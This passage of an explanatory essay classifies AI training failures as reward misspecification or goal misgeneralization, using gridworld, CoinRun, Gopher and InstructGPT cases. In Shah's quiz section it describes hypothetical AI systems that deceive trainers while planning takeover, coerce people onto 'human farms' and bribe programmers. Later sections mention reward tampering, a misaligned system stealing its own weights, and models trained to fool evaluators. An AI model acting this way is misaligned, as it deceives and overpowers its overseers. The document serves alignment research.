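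In Monster Gridworld, by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster attacks it. Shields earn no points, but an attack on a shielded agent destroys both the monster and the shield. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were usually around, so shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the monsters eventually ran out, but the agent kept collecting shields when it should have switched to apples.

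Training did not include the later part of a long episode, so under the coverage rule the fault is the same sort as in CoinRun. A designer could have made shields less attractive by cutting the penalty for an attack to a tenth of a point, but the agent would then have been too careless about monsters. Changing the rewards could prevent the unwanted behaviour here only by making them differ from what the designer wanted.

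A member of the team later recalled in an online discussion that this game took a lot of adjustment. Early agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. The experiment therefore shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens when nobody is trying to produce it.

Cultural Transmission needed no such adjustments. An agent in a simulated 3D world gained reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting them in a wrong one. In training, it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. The experimenters then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed it too, although it could observe its negative rewards.

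The rewards were correct in both phases. Training included no guides that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and relabelling would not have helped, because following the expert in training always meant visiting them in the right order. The negative rewards in the test were evidence that something was wrong, but the agent had apparently not learned to use them to choose whom to follow.

Another of the team's games, Tree Gridworld, has no separate test phase. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees and keeps learning throughout. It first learned to chop as fast as possible, which wiped out the trees, although chopping more slowly would have earned more over time. The trees eventually grew back, and the agent learned to chop sustainably. If the trees had been unable to grow back, the agent could never have recovered.

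We can still apply the coverage rule by treating everything before the trees ran out as training, in which case the agent had too little experience of scarcity. For systems that learn continually, Ngo separately proposes calling a failure outer if better rewards during deployment could have changed the system's goals quickly enough to prevent disaster. By this standard, whether a failure under the same reward function counts as outer could depend on how fast the agent learns and how fast the trees disappear.

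### Cases that use examples or human ratings

Goal misgeneralization doesn't require a reward function. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model made by DeepMind, with ten example dialogues. In each one, the model evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown numbers. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

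In this case, the reward rule has to mean the rule for a good answer, which is to ask for whatever is missing and then calculate. The ten examples followed that rule, so the feedback was correct, but none contained an expression the model could evaluate without asking. Relabelling them wouldn't have helped, since asking was right in all ten. The inductive biases here include everything Gopher learned in pretraining, because the prompt doesn't change its weights.

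Shah and colleagues' flight-booking assistant is the easiest case to check completely. It searches explicitly for weights that reproduce Alice's two past choices, which were correct by definition but mainly reflected her dislike of stops. Under the coverage rule, the assistant therefore lacked choices that would have tested her views on cost and night flights separately.

Ngo's test gives an odd result. Suppose we change the second of Alice's choices, so that she takes the one-stop day flight costing 7 instead of the non-stop night flight costing 8. Let $c$, $s$ and $n$ be the weights on cost, stops and night flights. Her first choice, a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop day flight costing 8, requires $7c + n > 8c + s$. The changed choice also has to beat both alternatives, a non-stop night flight costing 8 and a one-stop night flight costing 5. These conditions simplify to

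$$n > c + s, \qquad s > c + n, \qquad 2c > n$$

Adding the first two gives $c < 0$, and the third then gives $n < 0$. Any weights that fit the data must now be negative for both cost and night flights, so the assistant will book the cheap day flight that Alice wants.

Changing one of the two labels is therefore enough to prevent the failure, so it counts as an outer alignment failure if the test is applied literally. But the change replaces a correct label with a false one. An assistant trained on the false label would book Alice a flight with a stop when she wanted the non-stop one.

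Ngo writes of "easily-corrected" training data, which suggests he means only changes that correct a mistake. On that reading, the test is much closer to the feedback rule, because correct feedback contains nothing to correct. The test still adds a useful measure of how much each mistake mattered.

The search also makes the inductive bias unusually easy to see. More than one set of weights fits, so the result depends on the order in which the program tries them or on how it breaks ties. A designer could restrict the search to negative weights, because hardly anyone likes paying more or flying at night. This would rule out the failure without adding any data. The designer would also clearly be specifying a bias, since they would know exactly what the restriction does to the assistant's goal.

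InstructGPT gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, and people dispute whether its training feedback was correct. Under the reward rule, the model misgeneralized if its raters, whom OpenAI had told to put helpfulness first, would have preferred a polite refusal. Otherwise, it learned what they rewarded.

Under the feedback rule, the classification depends instead on the ratings InstructGPT actually received. If these were as noisy as one of its authors guessed, neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes the feedback well. Training probably also included few harmful questions, which would be a fault under the coverage rule. If a small number of ratings had most of the effect, better instructions to the raters could have prevented the failure, and it would be an outer failure under Ngo's test.

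The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an easier case to classify. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The evaluators approved wrong answers during training, so this is misspecification under both the reward rule and the feedback rule.

### When the designer's wish is undecided

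The reward rule has a different problem with the maze in which an agent trained on yellow lines preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Neither object is a yellow line, so "reach the yellow line" doesn't determine which one should earn the reward.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines and not gems. If the designer wanted yellow objects, the same behaviour from the same network is a success. CoinRun needs no such condition, because nobody disputes what counts as a coin when it is placed in the middle of a level.

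The table shows how each rule classifies these cases, on the assumption that the designer of the yellow-gem maze wanted lines. It also includes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for going in circles, for comparison.

| Case | Reward rule | Feedback rule | Coverage rule: what training lacked | Set-up rule | Ngo's test: could other rewards have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
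| CoinRun | No fault | No fault | Coins away from the end | Fault | No |
| Keys and Chests | No fault | No fault | Mazes with spare keys | Fault | Possibly, with a penalty for carrying several keys |
| Monster Gridworld | No fault | No fault | Time after the monsters have gone | Fault | Only by misstating the goal |
| Anti-expert | No fault | No fault | Guides that go wrong | Fault | No |
| Gopher's expressions | No fault | No fault | Expressions with no unknowns | Fault | No |
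| Flight booking | No fault | No fault | Choices that separate cost and night flights from stops | Fault | Only by misstating Alice's choice |
| InstructGPT on stealing | Disputed | Disputed | Probably harmful questions | Fault | Probably, with more consistent ratings |
| Yellow-gem maze | Unclear | No fault | Lines in other colours | Fault | No |
| CoastRunners | Fault | Fault | Nothing; the score itself was wrong | Fault | Yes |

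The set-up rule classifies every case the same way, so it can't distinguish these failures. The reward and feedback rules separate CoastRunners from CoinRun but classify most of the other cases alike. The coverage rule is the most informative for a developer because it identifies what to add to training.

The reward and feedback rules rarely give different results in the table because most of these experimenters used a reward that was correct everywhere. The results differ for a reward like the one for reaching the coin's usual square, which is wrong when the coin is elsewhere but never reinforced the wrong behavior in training.

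### Shah's quiz

Rohin Shah, lead author of the paper behind several of these examples, tested whether researchers agree on the labels. He gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers two scenarios about an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). In one scenario, programmers reward the system by merging its useful pull requests, and they always judge usefulness correctly during training. After deployment, the system forces people on "human farms" to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

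The other scenario is the same, except that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful requests only to trick the programmers, while already planning to take over the world.

Most of the researchers classed the shorter scenario as outer misalignment, and almost all classed the longer one as inner misalignment. Shah argues that this can't be right, because the longer scenario is the shorter one with more information. If the longer scenario is clearly inner misalignment, the shorter one must be either inner or ambiguous.

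The survey was small and informal, and Shah reports that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is better evidence of first reactions than of considered views. One reader offered a partial defence, arguing that the shorter scenario is ambiguous but much more likely to involve outer misalignment. Shah agreed that this makes sense if the reward function and the training distribution together count as the outer part, but said he would be surprised if more than one of the researchers he asked had thought about it that way.

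Shah suspects that many people use a shortcut, calling a failure outer if the story is about the training process and inner if it is about the system's reasoning. This fits the answers he got. But most serious failures involve both a training process that produces a bad system and a system that reasons its way to a bad outcome, so the shortcut can't classify them as one or the other.

He also criticized three more careful methods. The reward rule is part of a method that compares what the designers wanted, the objective they used and what the system does. Applying it to the quiz raises the same difficulty as applying it to the coding system that bribed programmers to click "merge". That system's failure is inner if the objective was the programmers' judgement of the code and outer if the objective was getting them to merge it, and nothing in training determines which of these was the objective.

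The feedback rule avoids this difficulty, and Shah thinks it is more closely connected to repairs. But it requires a definition of good feedback. If good feedback only means approving useful requests and rejecting useless ones, both scenarios are inner failures. If it also means checking that the system wrote each request for the right reasons, the longer scenario is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded an attempt to trick them. The shorter scenario is then ambiguous, because it doesn't include the system's reasons.

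Even under the simpler definition, to know whether the feedback was good, we might have to ask how the programmers would have judged a request that the system could have written in training but didn't. An example is a request that declined to add a feature because it would create a security hole.

Shah thinks Ngo's approach of looking for the main cause is an improvement for thinking about these problems intuitively. But he doubts that anyone can make it precise, because a failure often has no single root cause.

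Shah concludes that people should stop trying to classify every failure as outer or inner misalignment. He still considers CoinRun and CoastRunners clear cases of goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, respectively. The problem with the pull-request system doesn't arise in CoinRun because CoinRun's reward is a program, and people agree on what reward it would give on a new level.

This is a good reason to call CoinRun's reward correct, but it doesn't settle whether the training levels are part of the specification. Under the coverage rule, the fault lies in those levels. One reader made a similar point about the quiz, arguing that both scenarios are failures of both kinds because the rewards didn't contain enough information to determine the goal, and the system then developed a bad goal that the rewards didn't rule out.

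### Failures with several causes

The cause of a failure is easiest to name when only one change would have prevented it. In CoinRun, moving some of the coins was enough to prevent the failure, and using a network with a strong preference for small objects might have been enough too. If either change would have worked without the other, we can call the levels or the network the cause only by treating the other as fixed. An engineer will naturally blame whichever one they can change, such as the levels if they have to use a particular network.

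*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a forum post by a self-described beginner, makes this point with a game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward for exploiting a glitch to throw a ramp, a crucial tool for the seekers, out of the playing area. People usually call this reward misspecification, but the designers could have fixed it either by penalizing the trick or by repairing the game's physics and leaving the reward unchanged.

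The post applies the same approach to CoinRun and suggests that the designers could give a larger reward for reaching the coin quickly, stop the algorithm from settling on one strategy too early, or make the coin's pixels more prominent.

The speed bonus probably wouldn't help, because the fastest way to the coin was also the fastest way to the end on every training level. Langosco and colleagues' agent also had a mild incentive to hurry already, because their algorithm discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, which makes a coin 100 steps further away worth about 10 percent less. Making the coin more prominent is a better idea, since it resembles changing the relative size of the inputs in the two-feature model.

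A commenter on the post objected that looking for root causes doesn't help with planning, because it doesn't divide the safety problem into parts that would add up to a solution. That is a fair criticism of using root causes to plan research, but it matters less to someone who has a failed agent and wants to know what to change.

Some failures combine bad feedback with unexpected generalization. In emergent misalignment, the insecure code that the model trained on counts as a fault under the feedback rule, but it alone doesn't explain why the model became malicious elsewhere.

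Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward, has received three labels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Hubinger classes a model that hacks its own loss as an outer alignment failure. Ngo thinks neither label is quite right and puts tampering in a category of its own. All three could agree on what the system did, since they differ only over whether the designer's specification includes the hardware and software that calculate the reward.

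*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) addresses the same difficulty for AI risks in general. It groups them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, based on which risks need similar countermeasures, and describes many real scenarios as mixtures. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. The paper recommends combining the countermeasures for each part instead of assigning the scenario to a single group.

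### What each label recommends

The same approach works for the smaller failures, because each label calls for a different repair. If the reward function or the feedback caused the failure, the designer should change it, for example by rewarding the boat for progress around the course or by giving raters clearer instructions. Such a change would not have fixed the failure in CoinRun, because the reward there was already correct.

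If coverage is at fault, the designer should add situations in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. For the cases in the table, these would include coins in the middle of levels, mazes with spare keys, longer episodes with monsters, unreliable guides and expressions with no unknowns. They are easy to list now because the experimenters have already shown what goes wrong. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* can find such situations without advance knowledge of the proxy, but only if the developer can train on them with correct rewards.

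If the inductive biases are at fault, the designer should change the network, the training algorithm or what the system learned beforehand. One approach has been to train agents on goals described in ordinary language, in the hope of favouring the intended generalization. Classifying a case under the set-up rule doesn't show the designer what to change, because the rule covers the reward, the levels and the biases together.

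If a failure counts as inner on Ngo's test, the designer shouldn't rely on changing the rewards to fix it. But the test doesn't determine whether they should change the levels or the network, and in CoinRun the levels were much easier to change.

Some repairs don't require finding the cause. Researchers have studied agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help, though asking has a drawback. This could help even when a developer can't produce distinguishing situations before deployment. Such an agent might stop at a coin in the middle of a level and ask whether to take it, if it could tell that the level was unlike those it had trained on.

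Shah's plan for building aligned systems also avoids classifying failures after they happen. The developer first decides what counts as good feedback, then sets up a process to provide it, and then looks for new situations in which the system would act badly. The developer can fix these problems by training on those situations or by changing the architecture so that the system generalizes differently. For InstructGPT, this could mean both telling raters clearly how to judge harmful requests and adding more harmful requests to the training data. OpenAI then wouldn't have to know how the original raters would have judged a refusal.
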